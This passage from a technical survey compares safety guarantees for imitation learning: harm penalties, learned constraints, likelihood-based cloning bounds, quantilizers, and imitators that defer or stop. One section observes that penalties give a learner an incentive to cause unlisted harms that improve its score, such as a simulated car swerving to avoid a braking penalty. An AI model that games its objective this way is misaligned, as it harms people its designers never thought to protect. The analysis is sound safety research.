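M(ν) + λ·⟨ν, c⟩,

where M(ν) is the matching error between the imitator and the recordings, c is a harm that is never negative, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The driving method has roughly this form. If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, its final score can't be worse than that policy's score by more than the optimiser's shortfall O:

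M(ν) + λ·⟨ν, c⟩ ≤ M(μ) + λ·⟨μ, c⟩ + O.

M(μ) is not zero, because the recordings are finite. Both terms on the left are at least zero, so dropping each in turn gives two bounds:

⟨ν, c⟩ ≤ ⟨μ, c⟩ + (M(μ) + O)/λ,

M(ν) ≤ λ·⟨μ, c⟩ + M(μ) + O.

Suppose the demonstrator does harm in 0.1% of steps, M(μ) + O is 0.01, and λ is 10. The imitator then does harm in at most 0.2% of steps, and its matching error is at most 0.02. With the harm in the discriminator class and no penalty, the bound on harm would be 1.1% at best. A larger λ tightens the bound on harm but loosens the bound on matching error, so a designer who raises λ is prioritizing safety on the named harm over fidelity to everything else in the class.

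If the demonstrator never does the harm, the term λ·⟨μ, c⟩ disappears and a heavy penalty adds nothing directly to the second bound, though in practice it may make optimisation harder, which increases O. This is an advantage for rare harms. Matching a rate of one in a million requires a huge number of recordings, but a penalty doesn't require an estimate of the demonstrator's rate. The learner has to measure only its own rate, during practice runs or in a simulator, which can still take millions of steps.

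A penalty can only discourage a behavior, so the designer has to know that less of it is better. Hard braking is an awkward case because human drivers sometimes brake hard for good reasons, and these simulated drivers are supposed to behave like people. If people brake hard in 1% of steps and λ is 10, the second bound allows an extra matching error of 0.1.

The size of each penalty matters too. If the braking penalty applies at every step, ten steps a second, one second of hard braking adds up to a penalty of 5R, while a collision that counts for a single step adds only R. Alone, these penalties could favor hitting another car over braking for it. Collisions fell anyway, perhaps because the discriminator also discouraged them or because the policy learned to keep its distance. Still, a designer who gets the weights wrong can make a listed harm worse, and feature matching was supposed to remove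 the need to choose weights.

Like a task reward, a penalty also creates an incentive to cause unlisted harms when doing so improves the score. A car that swerves into the next lane to avoid the braking penalty may frighten other drivers without triggering any of the three penalties. Neither bound limits such a harm unless the discriminator class covers it.

### Learning the constraints from demonstrations

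A designer could try to learn from the recordings what the demonstrator was careful to avoid, instead of writing penalties by hand. Kim and colleagues studied this approach in 2023. In the simplest case, the task reward is known, and a planner searches for the best policy under the constraints learned so far. If that policy earns more reward than the demonstrator by doing something the demonstrator didn't do, the learner adds a constraint against that behavior, and the planner searches again.

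Suppose the task is to cross a warehouse as quickly as possible. The shortest route takes 10 steps and passes a packing station, but the driver always takes a route of 14 steps. The four extra steps suggest that the driver has a reason to avoid the station, but they don't show what it is. It could be the people who work there, a wet floor or habit.

The inference works only when breaking the constraint would have had some benefit. Suppose the warehouse has an open loading ramp at its far end, and using it would not have made any of the recorded deliveries faster. The recordings would be the same whether the driver thinks the ramp is deadly or safe. If the ramp is a shortcut for a later delivery, the learner has no evidence against taking it.

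A cautious learner could forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. On a grid of 2,500 cells, a recording in which the driver visits 50 would leave 2,450 forbidden, including most of the places the cart will need to go. Recordings of other tasks help, because a cell that a careful driver enters for any delivery is presumably allowed. If deliveries to 20 different places covered 600 cells, 1,900 would remain in doubt. The learner could reasonably forbid the ones on shortcuts that the driver passed up. For the rest, the designer would have to choose between caution and usefulness without help from the data.

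Learned constraints also come from a class of functions, so the learner still has to assume that the class contains the true constraint. If a constraint can depend only on the cell, the learner can't represent a rule against driving fast in the packing station when people are present. It might instead close the station to all traffic or allow any speed there. Even with a richer class, the learner needs demonstrations in which the driver slows down near people when going faster would have saved time, and a driver who was never in a hurry doesn't provide them.

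## Which guarantees cover costs that nobody listed?

Larger discriminator classes, penalties and learned constraints all require someone to choose a class of costs or constraints. Other guarantees avoid that choice by limiting the probability of every event, meaning any set of runs, such as all the runs in which a cart hits somebody. Nobody has to list the harms, but these guarantees need other assumptions, usually that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy.

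### Comparing whole runs by likelihood

Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss picks the policy in a class Π that makes the recorded actions most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that its guarantee covers whole runs, not just single actions. The probability of a run is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the environment. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable also makes the recorded runs most probable.

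Foster and colleagues measure the difference between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their runs:

h² = Σ over runs of ( √P_D(run) − √P_π(run) )²,

where P_D and P_π are the probabilities under the demonstrator and the imitator. It is 0 when the two always agree and 2 when they never produce the same run. If Π is finite and contains the demonstrator's policy, then with n recorded runs and probability at least 1 − δ,

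h² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof starts from the average of √(P_π/P_D) over the demonstrator's runs, which is 1 − h²/2. For n independent runs, the product of these square roots averages (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a policy at distance h makes the n runs at least as likely as the demonstrator's policy does is also at most e^(−nh²/2). Summing this limit over all |Π| policies and setting the total to δ gives the bound.

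With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 34,000 recorded runs are enough for h² = 0.001. A warehouse grid with 2,500 cells and five actions per cell has 5^2,500 deterministic policies, and that class needs about 8 million runs.

This argument uses no cost function. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the state records the whole history, the worst gap over all rewards that total between 0 and 1 over a run exactly equals the total variation distance between the two distributions over runs. In effect, the discriminator class contains every such reward function. That class is too rich for matching, but cloning only has to choose among the policies in Π, which can be distinguished with a finite sample.

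### From runs to rare events

Suppose an event has probability p under the demonstrator and r under the imitator. List the square roots of the runs' probabilities as a vector for each policy, keeping only the runs that belong to the event. The two vectors have lengths √p and √r, and the distance between them is at most h. By the triangle inequality, √r ≤ √p + h, so

r ≤ (√p + h)².

For h² = 0.001 and an event that happens to the demonstrator once in a million runs, the bound is about 0.00106, or one run in 940, which is about a thousand times the demonstrator's rate. A purely additive bound would be 30 times worse, because the total variation distance for the same h² could be as large as 0.032. Guaranteeing that the imitator stays below twice the demonstrator's rate would take h² = 0.00000017, or about 200 million recorded runs for the class of a million policies. The number of runs needed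 grows like 1/p, where p is the demonstrator's rate, as in the variance-based bound of Li and colleagues.

The event can be anything that a run determines. It can be "more than ten hard brakes", even without a running count, or the courier taking both shortcuts in one trip, which the occupancy measure could not reveal. The guarantee still does not cover a harm that depends on grip force if the recordings omit the force, because the learner then has no complete actions to clone.

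The same argument works for a cost C that lies between 0 and R for each run. Weighting each squared difference by the cost gives

E_π[C] ≤ ( √E_D[C] + h·√R )².

If the demonstrator averages two close steps in a 100-step run, the imitator averages at most 3.0 when h² = 0.001. Foster and colleagues prove a better bound for deterministic demonstrators, with an added cost of at most 4R·h², or 0.4 steps here. Their proof uses the chance that the two policies choose different actions at some point in a run. Until they do, they visit the same states, so that chance is the same whichever policy chooses the actions. For a stochastic demonstrator, the main term in their bound is √(6σ²)·h, where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total cost. They also prove that no learner can improve the dependence on σ in general, even by querying the demonstrator.

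Earlier analyses gave much larger bounds for cloning over long runs. Xu and colleagues use the average error per state, and their bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, costs of at most 1 and a divergence of 0.001, the bound is 894, although the total cost can't exceed 100. Part of the difference comes from how error is measured, since errors per step add up over the run. But Foster and colleagues also show a real reduction in the data needed. When one policy serves all time steps and the demonstrator is deterministic, the number of recordings needed grows only linearly with the horizon. If the warehouse cart instead had a separate table for each of its 100 steps, ln|Π| would be 100 times larger, and reaching h² = 0.001 would take about 800 million runs.

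Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with this account. They used a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that totals did not grow with the horizon. Longer runs did not make the cloned policy worse, at least on each task's own reward.

### When the policy class misses the demonstrator

The assumption that Π contains the demonstrator's policy replaces the assumption about the cost. A class of only memoryless policies fails this assumption for the earlier courier, whose choices depend on memory. Every policy in that class has h² of at least 0.59, so the event bound exceeds 1 for any event that the demonstrator causes in more than about 5.5% of trips. The bound is still 59% for the trip with both shortcuts, which the demonstrator never makes.

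Training may also fail to find the best policy available. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how large the learned policy's h² can be compared with the smallest h² in the class. For the logarithmic loss, the ratio can be infinite. Suppose a driver honks once in 10,000 steps and the class contains two policies. One drives exactly like the driver but never honks, and the other drives badly but sometimes honks. Over 100 steps, the good policy has an h² of only 0.01. But if the recordings contain even one honk, the good policy assigns it probability zero, so its loss is infinite and training selects the bad policy.

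Forbidding such zero probabilities helps, but the error can still grow with the horizon T. If the demonstrator never takes an action more than W times as often as a candidate policy would, the ratio of the imitator's h² to that of the best policy in the class is of order T·ln W. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this growth can occur even with unlimited data. Ignoring constants and ln W, a class whose best policy has h² = 0.001 could produce an imitator with h² = 0.1 over 100 steps, and the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million event would then be 10%.

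The ρ-estimator avoids this growth. It compares pairs of policies on whole runs, using a function of the likelihood ratio that stays between −1 and 1, so a single honk can't decide the outcome. The resulting h² is within a constant factor of the best in the class, plus the usual sampling error. But the method has to search for the policy whose strongest rival beats it by the least, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical for large classes. They prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid the factor of T in general, although the class in their construction comes exponentially close to the demonstrator. For a simplified kind of language model, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When there are only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the factor, and for any fixed K an algorithm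 achieves about T/K in polynomial time.

Distilling a large language model into a smaller one is a more favourable case because the teacher's probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues use them to mix a little of the teacher into each candidate policy during training, which removes the problem of zero probabilities. An engineer can also estimate h² by averaging √(P_π/P_D) over answers from the teacher. With 100,000 answers, an estimate of h² = 0.001 would be accurate to about 0.0002.

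If the squared distance is 0.01 at every token, a 500-token answer has h² = 1.84, close to the maximum of 2, and the event bound is useless. The two models may still give equally good answers in different words. Hellinger distance counts every difference, even harmless ones, because the guarantee has to cover every cost.

Nobody can compute P_D for a human demonstrator, but the recordings contain the demonstrator's actions. If a larger network predicts actions in held-out recordings noticeably better, the smaller policy class must have been missing something. A policy class can pass this check and still be inadequate, since both networks may lack the same input. The recordings don't allow even this limited check for an unlisted cost.

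### Limiting how much likelier anything becomes

For rare harms, a limit on the ratio of the two probabilities would be more useful than a limit on their difference. Suppose that no run is more than 1/q times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. Multiplying each run's probability by its cost and adding up gives

E_π[C] ≤ E_D[C]/q

for every cost that is never negative, with no upper limit on its size. An event that the demonstrator never causes stays impossible.

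Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to build such a policy, called the quantilizer. It ranks the demonstrator's possible actions by a score the designer supplies, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the demonstrator takes them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) limits the expected cost to 10 times the demonstrator's for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. For example, if a driver clips a shelf on one trip in 10,000, a policy that draws from the fastest tenth of the driver's trips does so on at most one trip in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every clipped shelf occurs on a trip in the fastest tenth.

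Taylor's 2016 theorem also shows that no policy with the same worst-case limit on hidden costs scores higher than the quantilizer. Carey (2019) restates the argument in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If a policy makes some action 1/q times as likely as the demonstrator does, all of the hidden cost might come from that action, so the largest such ratio determines the worst case. For a given largest ratio, a policy scores highest by moving as much probability as possible to the top-ranked actions, as the quantilizer does.

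The bound prevents the imitator from doing something harmful much more often than the demonstrator, but it doesn't prevent it from doing something valuable less often. If the value of a good act has a known maximum, the designer can count the failure to do it as a cost and still get a bound. Carey shows that when hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, quantilization has no guarantee and pure imitation has the best worst case.

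The ratio also has to apply to whole runs. If a policy quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.9, the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each action, but it can reach (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000, over 100 steps. MIRI likewise says that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to the true goal. On all three tasks, they did better than agents that maximised the score. Compared with plain imitation, they improved most clearly on a hopping robot with q = 0.01 and did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theorem applied. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top 1% contained only about four games to learn from.

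### Why samples can't certify a ratio

Suppose an outcome has probability one in a billion under the demonstrator and one in 10,000 under the imitator, which makes it 100,000 times as likely under the imitator. In 1,000 runs of each policy, there is still about a 90% chance that the outcome never appears, in which case the samples contain no evidence of the difference.

Researchers have studied this problem in differential privacy, a standard for publishing data about people that also limits a largest ratio, the factor by which one person's record can change the probability of any output. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that no finite number of samples can verify that an algorithm meets this standard without further information. Even with a full but untrusted description of the algorithm, verification takes at least on the order of 1/(βα²)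 samples, where β is the smallest probability of any outcome and α is the tolerance on the logarithm of the ratio. With β at one in a million and α = 0.1, that is about 100 million samples, ignoring constants.

Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) show in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that even estimating the largest ratio is impossible without assumptions, however low the required accuracy. They give an estimator that works when outcomes lie on an interval and their probability densities change slowly enough. That assumption would be a poor one for a harm like driving on the one-centimetre cable, because a policy's probability density may rise sharply in such a narrow region.

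A designer therefore has to build the limit in. One way is to ask the demonstrator for k plans and carry out the one with the best score. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the k, so its probability is at most k times the demonstrator's. This works if the demonstrator keeps supplying plans, but an automated system would usually draw them from a clone. The limit is then k times the clone's probability, which includes the clone's mistakes. In the earlier example, the demonstrator's one-in-a-million event could have a probability of 0.00106 under the clone, and choosing the best of ten plans could raise it to about 0.011.

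### Asking the demonstrator

An imitator that can ask for help has another way to limit the ratio. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the imitator starts with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it considers only the models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

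Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain. One drives fast with probability 0.9 and slowly with probability 0.1, and the other has probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator drives fast with probability 0.6, drives slowly with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.3. As long as the true model is among those considered, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. If it asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action, including when the demonstrator acts, is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. An imitator that asked with probability 0.3 at each of only ten steps would therefore make no event more than 1.3^10, or about 14, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting alone.

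The guarantee doesn't require the environment to reset, so it also applies where a crash would be final. The true model stays under consideration throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. However, the paper's limit on asking is weak because it bounds only the sum of θ³ over time, so the sum of θ, and with it the ratio, can grow without limit.

In the paper's toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants to three clients who quit if the recommendations stop looking right. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The theorem guarantees far less. With equal prior weights on the half-million models and an α of 10^−14, the bound on an event's probability stays above 1 unless the demonstrator's probability of that event is below roughly e^(−6×10^19). The guarantee is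 therefore best read as a proof that such an imitator can exist. The evidence that it works in practice comes from the simulation, where the list of models included the true one.

The paper names that assumption, along with the choice of α, as its main weakness. The imitator asks only when its models disagree, so if none of them slows down for pedestrians, they will all agree on driving fast and the imitator won't ask.

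### Stopping when the candidates disagree

A demonstrator may not be available to take over, and the environment may change after training. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that can stop partway through a run. The learner has full recordings from the training environment but recordings of only the states from the new one. For example, it might have detailed data from a fleet of cars in one city and dashcam footage from another.

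For deterministic policies, their algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It runs one of these and uses a small set of the others as validators, stopping at the first state where any validator would act differently. By symmetry, if K validators and one rival policy are all drawn at random from the same distribution, the rival is the only one to disagree first with probability at most 1/(K + 1), so the set can be small. A result from game theory then gives a way to choose validators that works against every rival, including the demonstrator's own policy.

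The guarantee limits how often the learner stops in the training environment and how much extra cost it incurs in the new environment before it stops. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 58,000 recordings from each environment limit stopping to 6.7% of runs and the extra cost to 28% of the largest possible total. Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In an unchanged environment, Foster and colleagues' theorem would limit the extra cost to 0.24% with the same number of recordings. Goel and colleagues allow the environment to change in any way, which explains much of the difference.

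The limit covers any cost with a bounded total, listed or not, but only until the learner stops. It excludes later harm, such as the harm a car may do after it halts in the middle of a junction. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the learner hands over to the demonstrator. That bound includes the cost of the rest of the run, and so any cost of leaving the demonstrator in a hopeless position. Neither version limits how often the learner stops in a very different environment, where it might stop on every run.

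If the policy class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy, the limits include a term of order √Δ, where Δ is the chance that the best available policy ever departs from the demonstrator during a run, in whichever environment that chance is higher. For Δ = 0.01, this term is about 0.1.

Goel and colleagues trained a learner on a simulated lunar lander without wind, then tested it with wind. They replaced the algorithm with a simpler heuristic that used three validators and 30 recordings from each environment. With a suitable threshold, the learner rarely handed over control without wind but did so much more often when wind was added. The theorem requires far more recordings than this, so validators may be useful even when there are too few recordings for the guarantee to apply.

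### The guarantees side by side

The table covers the guarantees from this and earlier sections. As before, ε is the matching error, W is the total weight on the discriminators, and e is the representation error.

| Guarantee | Costs covered | Key assumption | Form of the error | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, cost in the span | Weighted sums of discriminators | The true cost is such a sum | Additive: Wε per step | Practice runs, and a very small ε for rare harms |
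| Game-based matching | Sums of features with non-negative weights | Every listed feature is bad | Additive, but may guarantee an improvement | A wrong sign removes the protection |
| Matching, cost outside the span | Any bounded cost | Some sum of discriminators is close to the cost everywhere | Additive: Wε + 2e per step | Often useless for all-or-nothing harms |
| Matching with an upper function | A named harm | A sum of discriminators stays above the harm | Additive: that sum's average under the demonstrator, plus Wε | Someone must name the harm |
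| Penalty | A named harm | Practice runs can measure the harm | Additive, and smaller for a heavier penalty | A looser match on everything else |
| Cloning by likelihood | Every event and every bounded cost of a run | The policy class contains the demonstrator's policy | Mixed: at most (√p + h)² for an event | Many recordings, and errors that grow with run length if the assumption fails |
| ρ-estimator | Every event and every bounded cost of a run | The policy class comes close to the demonstrator's policy | Mixed, with h² within a constant factor of the best in the class plus sampling error | Impractical computation |
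| Quantilizer | Every non-negative cost | The designer can sample from the demonstrator's own distribution | Multiplicative: a factor of 1/q | Samples can't certify it, and a clone's errors grow by the same factor |
| Deferring imitator | Every event | The list of models contains the demonstrator, and α suits its prior weight | Neither: the bound falls extremely slowly as p shrinks | A demonstrator on call |
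| Selective imitator | Every cost with a bounded total, until it stops | The policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, and state recordings exist from the new environment | Additive: a fraction of the largest total cost | Unfinished runs, and no protection after stopping unless the demonstrator takes over |
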